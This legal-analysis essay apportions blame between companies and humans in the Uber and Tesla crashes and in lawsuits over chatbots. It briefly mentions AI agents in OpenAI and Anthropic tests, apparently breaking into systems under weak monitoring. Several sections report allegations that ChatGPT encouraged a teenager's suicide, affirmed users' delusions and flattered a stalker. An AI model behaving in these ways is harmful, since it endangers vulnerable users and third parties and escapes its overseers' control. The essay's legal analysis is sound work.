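After two fatal car crashes, American prosecutors and jurors had to divide responsibility between a company and the person supposed to be supervising its car. In 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had switched off or cut back several safeguards, but prosecutors charged only the employee behind the wheel. In 2019, a Tesla killed a young woman in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was looking for his phone. A jury put two thirds of the responsibility on the driver but ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, most of it as punishment.

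### The crash in Tempe

Late on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software was approaching at about 44 mph. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

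The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

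The software determined that Herzberg was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid braking violently for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, not if it would only reduce the impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

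Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

### What Uber had removed

The one-second delay mattered more because Uber had also weakened three other safeguards.

| Safeguard | What Uber had done | What it might have changed |
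|---|---|---|
| Volvo's factory collision warning and automatic brakes | Switched them off whenever its own software was driving | In Volvo's simulations, the brakes avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three |
| A second operator in the passenger seat | Removed this person in autumn 2017 | A colleague might have seen Herzberg, and would have made it harder to watch a show |
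| Checks on the operator's attention | Installed cameras but rarely reviewed the videos | Regular reviews might have caught Vasquez on an earlier trip, and a live alarm might have made her look up |

Uber had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's system. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems in the nine months after the crash. Volvo's simulations call for some caution, because they assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in showing that its brakes worked. The car was also moving at about the top speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard Volvo either avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

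The reason for removing the second operator is more disputed. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that having one operator per car let it run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that Uber's leaders were pressing operators to "crush miles" and that some employees heard the aim was to spread labour costs over more driving. Uber denies that cost was a factor. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told Wired that a solo driver would typically test only more mature software.

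Uber knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them doing so, retrained nine and fired nine. The true number was probably higher, since managers usually checked the videos only after someone reported a problem. Vasquez's supervisor had never watched any of hers.

On 13 March, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, also warned executives and lawyers by email about the car tests. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes his complaint that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Miller urged Uber to put the second operator back and run far fewer cars. Fortune (2018) reports that the head of the self-driving division was among the recipients.

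Uber's records are milder than Miller's account. They list 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller may have been counting minor damage and cars under human control. Five days is also a short time to reorganise a test programme, but it is long enough to take some of the cars off the road, and by then the second operators had been gone for about five months.

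Uber had removed two of the safeguards and had received a warning about one of them. It also knew from its disciplinary records that the remaining safeguard, the lone operator, was unreliable.

The result of Hand's formula depends on the precaution. According to Wired, operators earned up to $24 an hour. If a test car averaged 25 mph, a second operator cost about $1 a mile. With a life valued at $7 million, as in the UCLA example, a second operator is worth paying for if the precaution prevents at least one death in every 7 million miles. Uber was driving about 84,000 miles a week, so covering that distance would have taken more than a year and a half. The company could therefore argue that a second operator was not worth the money, although counting injuries would weaken the argument.

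An alarm that sounds when the operator looks away is much easier to justify. If it cost $1,000 a car, fitting it to the 40 cars in Tempe would only have to reduce the chance of one death by 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. Uber installed such an alarm after the crash.

### The NTSB's findings

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety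 plan. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of automated car tests.

The NTSB does not assign fault, so this list, with Vasquez first and Uber second, is not a verdict. A "probable cause" in the NTSB's sense need not be the worst conduct. Federal law also bars claimants from using the NTSB's report on an accident in a suit for damages over that accident.

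### Why prosecutors charged only the operator

The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, sent the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, because it had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) explains. In March 2019 Yavapai's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Polk gave no reasons, so any explanation must be inferred from Arizona law.

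To prove negligent homicide in Arizona, prosecutors must show a gross departure from reasonable care beyond reasonable doubt. Broadly, a company commits such a crime only if it breaches a specific legal duty, or if its directors or a senior manager commit, authorise or recklessly tolerate the conduct. Uber had few specific duties, since Arizona did not review applications for tests and none of its rules required a second operator or working factory brakes. Uber had moved its cars to Arizona from California in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company refused to get a testing permit.

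Prosecutors would therefore have needed to show that a particular senior person had tolerated a serious risk of death. Miller's email would have helped, but its recipients could have replied that they had only five days to act on it, and that their plan relied on an operator who then broke a basic rule. The case against Vasquez was much simpler. Arizona bans drivers from watching video, Uber banned phones, and a camera had filmed her looking down. Polk's letter recommended expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", which investigators could measure on the road.

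After clearing Uber, Polk returned the case to Maricopa County. The office there had worked with Uber, but with the company cleared, it could investigate everyone else without a conflict of interest. That was a logical way to handle the conflict. However, Polk cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company's safety culture, and there is no public sign that anyone reconsidered the decision.

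Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), so no civil court ruled on its conduct either. In the UCLA case, prosecutors charged both the professor and the university's governing body under a labour code that set out duties for each.

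### Blame on the nearest human

Some researchers compare an operator in Vasquez's position to a car's crumple zone, because the operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system and so shields the company that designed it. Her employer decided to switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, delay the software's response and have her work alone. It then left her responsible for whatever the software missed.

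The NTSB's own analysis supports much of this objection. It concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as the automation becomes more reliable. The car had asked Vasquez to take over only once that night, for a few seconds. Visual Expert, a website about human perception in accident cases, argues that the NTSB contradicted this analysis by naming her inattention as the probable cause. Uber could also have learned from Google. Wired reports that when Google asked employees to test its cars on their commutes in 2013, some typed on their phones or slept, and Google ended the experiment within weeks.

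The objection should not excuse Vasquez altogether. Losing focus after an hour of watching an empty road is a predictable human weakness, but Vasquez chose to stream a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Her choice was also predictable. Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photographs at the wheel told Wired that they would never have done it with a colleague in the car. Their claim is self-serving but believable. A company that has already caught 18 employees breaking a rule has to plan for others to break it. Uber's fault and Vasquez's both caused the death, because either an attentive operator or working factory brakes would probably have saved Herzberg.

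Prosecuting Vasquez was therefore defensible, but laws that made her the only person likely to be prosecuted are harder to defend, because her conviction gives other companies little reason to change how they design tests. It may even encourage them to keep one low-paid employee in the car who can take the blame.

### The crash in Key Largo

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was using it in his Model S when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph, according to Carrier Management (2026), passing a stop sign and a flashing red light. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car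 and one of the pedestrians, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*.

McGee settled separately with the victims, who sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, a crash in which the driver had been drinking. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, *Benavides* was the first such trial with a third-party victim. Tesla again blamed the driver. Judge Beth Bloom ruled before the trial that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective, and let the main claims go ahead.

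### What Tesla knew

Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways with no junctions, and told owners so in its manual. But its software let drivers switch Autopilot on elsewhere, including on the road in Key Largo. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had deliberately chosen not to restrict it. Michigan Public (2025) reports that their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, also told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people.

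Tesla also had a public warning. In May 2016 a Model S on Autopilot had driven into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that the driver had been inattentive and had relied too much on the automation. In September 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and get better at sensing when drivers stop paying attention. Most of the manufacturers replied with their plans. In February 2020 the NTSB's chairman said Tesla was the only one that had not formally responded.

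Tesla did explain its position on the first recommendation. It told investigators of another fatal crash in Florida that such limits did not apply to Autopilot because the driver decides where it is suitable. Leaving that decision to drivers would be reasonable if they usually judged well, but by then Tesla had good evidence that some did not.

This warning was stronger than the one Uber received. It came from a federal agency that had investigated a fatal crash, it described both of the weaknesses that mattered in Key Largo, and it arrived 19 months before the crash there. Tesla's best answer is that the NTSB can only recommend safety changes, and that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can order them, had not required either measure.

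The victims still had to show that the missing safeguards contributed to the crash. After the verdict, Tesla said that McGee's foot had been on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car then or since would have prevented the crash. This is a serious argument about braking, because the car would not slow down by itself while he pressed the pedal. It is a weaker answer to the claim that Autopilot should not have worked on that road at all, because a driver who knows he is steering the car himself is much less likely to bend down and search the floor.

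### From $129 million to $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. News reports put the award at either $329 million or $243 million, depending on whether they included the driver's share. Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict* sets out the full award, from which Tesla's part can be calculated.

| Step | Calculation | Amount |
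|---|---|---|
| Compensation for all the victims' losses | Set by the jury | $129 million |
| Tesla's share of it | 33% × $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | Against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $42.6 million + $200 million | $242.6 million |

The other 67% of the compensation, about $86 million, was McGee's share. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own percentage, so the victims could not collect that money from Tesla. Under the older rule of joint liability, which some states keep in whole or part, they could have claimed the full $129 million from Tesla, leaving Tesla to recover what it could from McGee. When one party has little money, the way fault is divided largely decides how much the victims receive.

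The punitive damages were not reduced by two thirds, because they were a penalty for Tesla's own conduct. But the two sides had agreed before the trial to cap them at three times the compensation, and they disagree about what "compensation" meant. Tesla says it meant Tesla's own share, which would cap the punitive damages at about $128 million and cut the award by about $72 million. The victims say it meant the whole $129 million, which would put the cap at $387 million and leave the award unchanged.

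### What the jury had to find to punish Tesla

The jury could order Tesla to pay compensation if it found only that a defect in the car, or in its warnings, had helped to cause the harm. Punitive damages required more serious fault, such as gross negligence. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) quotes the jury instructions, which defined gross negligence as conduct "so reckless or wanting in care that it constituted a conscious disregard" for the safety of others. Florida also requires clear and convincing evidence of such fault, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities.

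The $200 million in punitive damages, unlike the $42.6 million in compensatory damages, therefore depended on what Tesla knew. If Tesla had been unaware that drivers misused Autopilot, the design might still have been defective, but there would have been no conscious disregard. The judge also told jurors to consider how much Tesla knew about the danger, how badly it had behaved and how large its resources were, and not to ruin the company. Hanson Bridgett cites estimates that Tesla was worth about $1 trillion, so the punitive award was about 0.02% of its value and unlikely to ruin it (the firm misplaces the decimal point and gives 0.0002%).

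### Tesla's appeal

Tesla maintains that McGee alone was at fault. In a statement quoted in Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, it said that he had accepted responsibility "from day one". In its motion for a new trial, Tesla argued that the verdict defied Florida law, due process and common sense, and that references to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury. Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Electrek (2026) reports that before the trial Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of what it now owes.

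McGee's admission does not settle whether Tesla was also responsible, because he could accept responsibility without accepting all of it. The jury plainly believed him, since it assigned him twice Tesla's share of the responsibility.

Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, where several groups filed briefs on its side in July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business-friendly law, objects in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) to punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages divide responsibility for one crash, whereas punitive damages depend on the defendant's own attitude to a known danger. A company could therefore bear a third of the responsibility and still have acted recklessly.

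The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which leads a coalition of business groups, complains that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". Hand's reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, that an industry's habits do not settle what care requires, answers this complaint for the compensatory damages. The complaint is stronger against the punitive damages, because a jury has less reason to conclude that Tesla consciously disregarded people's safety if other manufacturers also let drivers use similar systems on ordinary roads and the regulator allowed it.

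Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, a limit they say Florida law requires. The argument for the limit is the narrowest objection and may be the most likely to succeed. The limit would reduce the damages but leave the finding against Tesla in place. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026.

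Tesla has been settling other cases, including one in September 2026 over a Model S on Autopilot that hit a fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. According to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim based partly on Musk's public statements to go ahead. The terms are confidential. Victims may well be better off with a certain payment than with years of appeals, but a settlement also prevents a jury from deciding what Tesla knew.

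### A private test and a product on sale

Herzberg and Benavides Leon were strangers to the companies whose technology was involved, and neither had agreed to take a risk for their benefit. Uber had far more control over the person at the wheel than Tesla did. Uber hired Vasquez, trained her, chose her route, filmed her and could have sent her home. Tesla sold McGee a car and could influence him afterwards only through its instructions, marketing and software.

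That difference affects who pays. If Herzberg's family had gone to trial, Uber, as Vasquez's employer, would probably have had to pay for her share of the fault as well as its own, so the division between them would have made no difference to the family. Tesla did not employ McGee, so it owed none of his 67% share. With the same percentages and losses, a company running its own test would owe $129 million in compensation, while the seller of a product owes $42.6 million.

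The difference is justified because a manufacturer cannot supervise millions of customers, and it would be unfair to hold it responsible for every foolish thing they do. But the easier it is for a seller to prevent a known kind of misuse, the less that misuse should excuse the seller. This makes the excuse weaker for software than for most products. A knife maker cannot stop a customer from using a knife badly, but Tesla could have programmed its cars not to offer Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for.

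OpenAI's July test was more like Uber's. OpenAI ran the agents itself and, like Uber, did not properly use the monitoring it had. There was no customer to share the blame, and an AI agent cannot be assigned a percentage of it. Many claims over chatbots are closer to *Benavides*, because the company can point to what the user did.

Anthropic's open internet connection falls somewhere between the two cases, because Anthropic was running a test on machines that its contractor Irregular controlled. Suppose one of the break-ins had caused $10 million of recoverable damage, and a jury assigned 60% of the responsibility to Irregular and 40% to Anthropic. If Anthropic were not liable for its contractor's mistakes, a rule like Florida's would let the victim collect only $4 million from Anthropic. The victim would have to seek the other $6 million from Irregular, and would bear whatever part of it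 Irregular could not pay.

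## Chatbots: when the company had warning of a user's danger

Most lawsuits over chatbots concern harm that a user did to himself or to others, such as by taking his own life, stalking a former partner or shooting strangers. The company replies that it did none of these things. The claimants answer that it had some warning, which could be anything from general worries about chatbots to an email from the victim. Almost all the evidence about these warnings is still allegation, because the cases have settled or have not yet reached trial.

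### Garcia v Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had fallen in love with it. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on the underlying model.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead, including claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and dismissed only a claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress. At that stage an American judge assumes that the facts the claimant alleges are true and decides whether the law would offer a remedy, so Conway made no finding about what the companies had done.

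The defendants argued that product liability law did not apply to words. Courts have often agreed. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, cites a Connecticut case in which a mother claimed that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court ruled that the game was not a product. Conway ruled that Garcia could treat Character.AI as a product when she complained of defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not when she complained of the ideas it expressed.

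*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on Eric Goldman's law blog, calls that distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The objection is strong for a chatbot's romantic manner, which consists entirely of words, but weaker for an age check, which works the same way whatever the chatbot says. The commentary adds that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars the government from requiring age checks online. A month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites, so that point now needs qualifying.

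Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", although she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, describes her analysis as cursory. It was brief, and it is hard to see what a chatbot's sentences are if they are not speech. But calling them speech would not have ended the case. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected the First Amendment defence of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend, mostly by text message, to kill himself, and upheld her manslaughter conviction.

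The evidence of knowledge in *Garcia* was general. By 2021, Google employees had worried that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text, and Google had decided not to release the model. Conway thought this could support an inference that Google actually knew the later product was defective. That is generous to Garcia, since a worry about how people read text is less specific than a warning about suicidal teenagers, and the companies might have dealt with the problem before releasing the later product.

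The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 and kept most of its terms private, so the question will go unanswered. Other judges may follow Conway's ruling but do not have to.

### Raine v OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

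The Raines also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o, the model their son used, into about a week so that it could launch in May 2024, a day before a Google event. Even if that is true, they have to show that the missing tests would have revealed the danger. It helps them somewhat that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Testing long conversations might have shown this, but the original plan may not have included such tests.

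The Raines later alleged that OpenAI had deliberately removed a safeguard. Its earlier guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. The Raines allege that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to keep the conversation going, let the user feel heard and suggest sources of help. This change was not necessarily careless, because someone in despair may be worse off if the chatbot abruptly stops answering. But it meant that OpenAI needed another safeguard for users who were getting worse. The Raines' strongest allegation is that OpenAI had such a safeguard and did not use it.

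According to the Raines, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and the number of flags rose from a few a week to more than 20 a week. Yet nothing ended the conversations or brought in a human. If no employee saw the flags, it is doubtful that OpenAI "knew" about Adam in the way it knew about the security alert of 27 June 2026, which its on-call staff investigated. The flags would then be more like Uber's recordings of its test drivers, which managers rarely watched, and OpenAI would be among those who ought to have found out.

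OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its answer to the suit in November 2025, it blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms barred people under 18 from using the product without a parent's consent and barred everyone from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

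The last point is OpenAI's strongest, because it shows that a safeguard was working. But it also counts against the company, because the system detected a crisis 100 times and carried on talking, without responding to how often the crisis came up. The terms of use are a weaker defence, since OpenAI could easily foresee that teenagers would ignore them. It could also foresee the kind of harm. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

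### The coordinated cases

By early 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen such suits in California's state courts. Judge Stephen Murphy brought them together on 3 February as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) recommended San Francisco as the venue and paused all twelve until a judge took charge of them. OpenAI supported the plan, but the Raines opposed it, presumably because they had sued first and had the most to lose from a delay.

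According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Their lawyers also blame features common to all the cases, such as a memory that stores intimate details and a tendency to agree with the user. Coordinating the cases lets one judge decide whether those features can be defects, but what OpenAI knew about each person will differ from case to case and remains to be settled.

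Murphy's order concerned only how to manage the litigation, and no court appears to have decided since whether OpenAI was at fault in any of the twelve cases. One case concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly agreed that she was spying on him. Adams's estate is suing in the coordinated proceedings, while Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI tried and failed to stop the federal case. Both claims rest on the same conversations, but Adams's estate has the easier one because OpenAI cannot say that she misused ChatGPT.

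Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Doe v OpenAI

In April 2026 a San Francisco woman, suing as Jane Doe, alleged that OpenAI had ignored repeated warnings about her former boyfriend. The *Complaint* (2026) by Edelson PC, which also represents the Raines, describes him as a 53-year-old entrepreneur who came to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea. ChatGPT allegedly rated him "a level 10 in sanity". After the couple separated, he had it write dozens of mock psychological reports about her. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. Doe says he sent such material to her family, friends and managers.

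| Date | What Doe alleges |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | OpenAI closed the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal the same day |
| 29 August | OpenAI restored the account and apologised for closing it by mistake |
| Around 31 August | He sent OpenAI frantic emails, one with a link to a report naming Doe; staff treated the matter as a login problem |
| 13 November | Doe told OpenAI that he was stalking her with ChatGPT's help and asked for a permanent ban |
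| 14 November | OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", then never wrote again |
| 31 December to 6 January | He threatened her, and asked in a text message who was going to kill her |
| January 2026 | Police arrested him; prosecutors brought four felony charges over bomb threats and an assault |

The August flag may be less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI has not explained what set it off, and a filter for weapons of mass destruction is not designed to detect stalkers. A warning about one kind of harm does not make every other kind foreseeable. Doe's lawyers also allege that when an employee restored the account, it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". Their evidence for the title is a screenshot from about 25 September, nearly four weeks later. The conversation may have existed in August, but Doe has not proved that it did, and she had not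 seen the chat logs when she sued.

Her own email of 13 November is much better evidence. It identified the man and the victim and described how he was using the product, and OpenAI's reply shows that somebody received it. If her account is accurate, OpenAI had a specific warning seven weeks before the explicit threats began. The reply may also matter because American courts sometimes impose a duty on someone who promises to help and leads the other person to rely on that promise.

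According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That fits the November email only if "the situation" means that a court had just ordered the man's release from custody. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the chat logs as an emergency measure to protect Doe, but did not find that OpenAI had been negligent.

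### Negligent entrustment

The first claim in Doe's suit is negligent entrustment. Someone who lends a car to a drunk friend is liable if the friend runs a person over, because the lender knew, or should have known, that this driver was dangerous. The claimant must show that the defendant controlled the thing, had reason to think the particular recipient would misuse it, and supplied it anyway.

The doctrine suits cases about warnings because it requires more than general knowledge that some customers are dangerous. A shop that sells 10,000 kitchen knives can be sure that a few buyers are violent, but it is liable only if it had reason to suspect the particular buyer. Before 28 August, OpenAI could have said it had no reason to suspect Doe's former boyfriend, but it would have much more trouble saying so after 13 November.

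OpenAI can object that the doctrine covers physical objects and that ChatGPT is a service. Courts have not settled this, but the objection seems to rest more on form than on substance. A lender who learns that the friend is drunk cannot easily get the car back, whereas OpenAI supplies ChatGPT again with every message and can stop at any time. If anything, that makes it harder to excuse OpenAI for continuing after a warning.

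Causation is a more serious problem. A man whose account OpenAI had closed could have opened another or moved to a different chatbot, and he could have left threatening voicemails without any software. Doe argues that ChatGPT let him produce more reports, and more authoritative-sounding ones, than he could have managed alone. That argument works for the humiliation the reports caused her, but less well for her fear of the voicemails.

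### Stacey v OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at a school, and then herself. Victims and their families have sued OpenAI in California for not telling the police about her conversations with ChatGPT, in suits that include *Stacey v OpenAI*. By September there were 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

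OpenAI admits that it found the shooter's use of ChatGPT alarming enough to ban her account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, and that she got around the ban by opening a second account. It says it considered telling the police but judged that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. British Columbia sued on 21 September. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's claim that staff recommended notifying the police and the company's leaders overruled them.

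If that is right, the case resembles the fire at UCLA more than *Raine*, because people with the power to act read the warning and decided not to. That would not prove they were careless. Leaders may reasonably reject a recommendation, and a court would want to know what the messages contained, what the staff said about them and whether anybody had the training to judge them.

OpenAI first responded to the suits by filing dozens of motions arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. That is a respectable argument, but the choice of court also affects how much OpenAI could have to pay. British Columbia has traditionally given bereaved families no damages for grief, and Canadian courts award much less in punitive damages than American juries do.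 OpenAI also cited the province's strong interest in the tragedy, but three days later the province itself chose to sue in California.

The province had hoped for a settlement. Its premier, David Eby, said that OpenAI had walked out of mediation, which he called "inexcusable and disgraceful", according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Florida has filed its own suit against OpenAI. A government can usually spend more money and time on a lawsuit than a bereaved family can, and it can often seek penalties or changes to a product as well as compensation.

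### The duty to warn strangers

American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from somebody else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he meant to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

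California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The court said that patient confidentiality gives way when the public is in danger. Reasonable care might mean warning the person, calling the police or something else, depending on the circumstances.

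Later law narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a teenager who had said he would kill some young child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable person. In 1985 California limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

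Under those rules, the Tumbler Ridge families have a problem unless the banned conversations pointed to a particular school or person. Doe was identifiable, but she already knew she was in danger, so a warning would not have helped her. She needed OpenAI to ban the user, so entrustment fits her case better than *Tarasoff*.

The larger question is whether a company with a flagged account knows as much about the user as a therapist knows about a patient. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what he meant, and is trained to tell a fantasy from a plan. A reviewer at OpenAI sees only text, and the user may be writing a novel. But the reviewer may have thousands of pages of it, including things the user would never tell a therapist.

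Some invented figures show how much the reliability of a warning depends on human review. Suppose ChatGPT has 700 million users and one in a million, or 700 people, is planning an attack. Software correctly flags 90% of them, or 630 people, and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 70,000 people. Fewer than 1% of the flagged users are dangerous. Now suppose trained staff read the flagged conversations, confirm 80% of the dangerous cases and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 504 dangerous users and about 700 harmless ones, so about 42% of the confirmed users are dangerous.

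A flag that trained staff have confirmed begins to resemble a therapist's judgment, which an automatic flag alone does not. So if staff did recommend calling the police in the Tumbler Ridge case, the argument that the company knew of the danger is stronger there than in a case that relies only on an automatic flag.

*Joshi v OpenAI*, over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, is a weaker case for saying that the company had warning. The widow of one of the victims alleges that ChatGPT had no proper way to refer dangerous conversations to a human. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That reply should not be enough if a reasonable company would have had people reviewing such conversations.

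### The user's own act

OpenAI's most general defence is that the user's decision was an intervening act that broke the causal link between the company's conduct and the harm. California now bars developers from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but they can still argue that a person caused it.

The usual reply is that an act does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A railway that lets a known attacker into a carriage cannot defend itself by arguing that he chose to attack. The House of Lords reasoned similarly in *Dorset Yacht* about young offenders who damaged a yacht. So if OpenAI was negligent because it let a dangerous man keep his account, his use of the account to threaten Doe is the result that care would have prevented. The reply does not work for harm of a different kind, or for harm that would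 have happened anyway.

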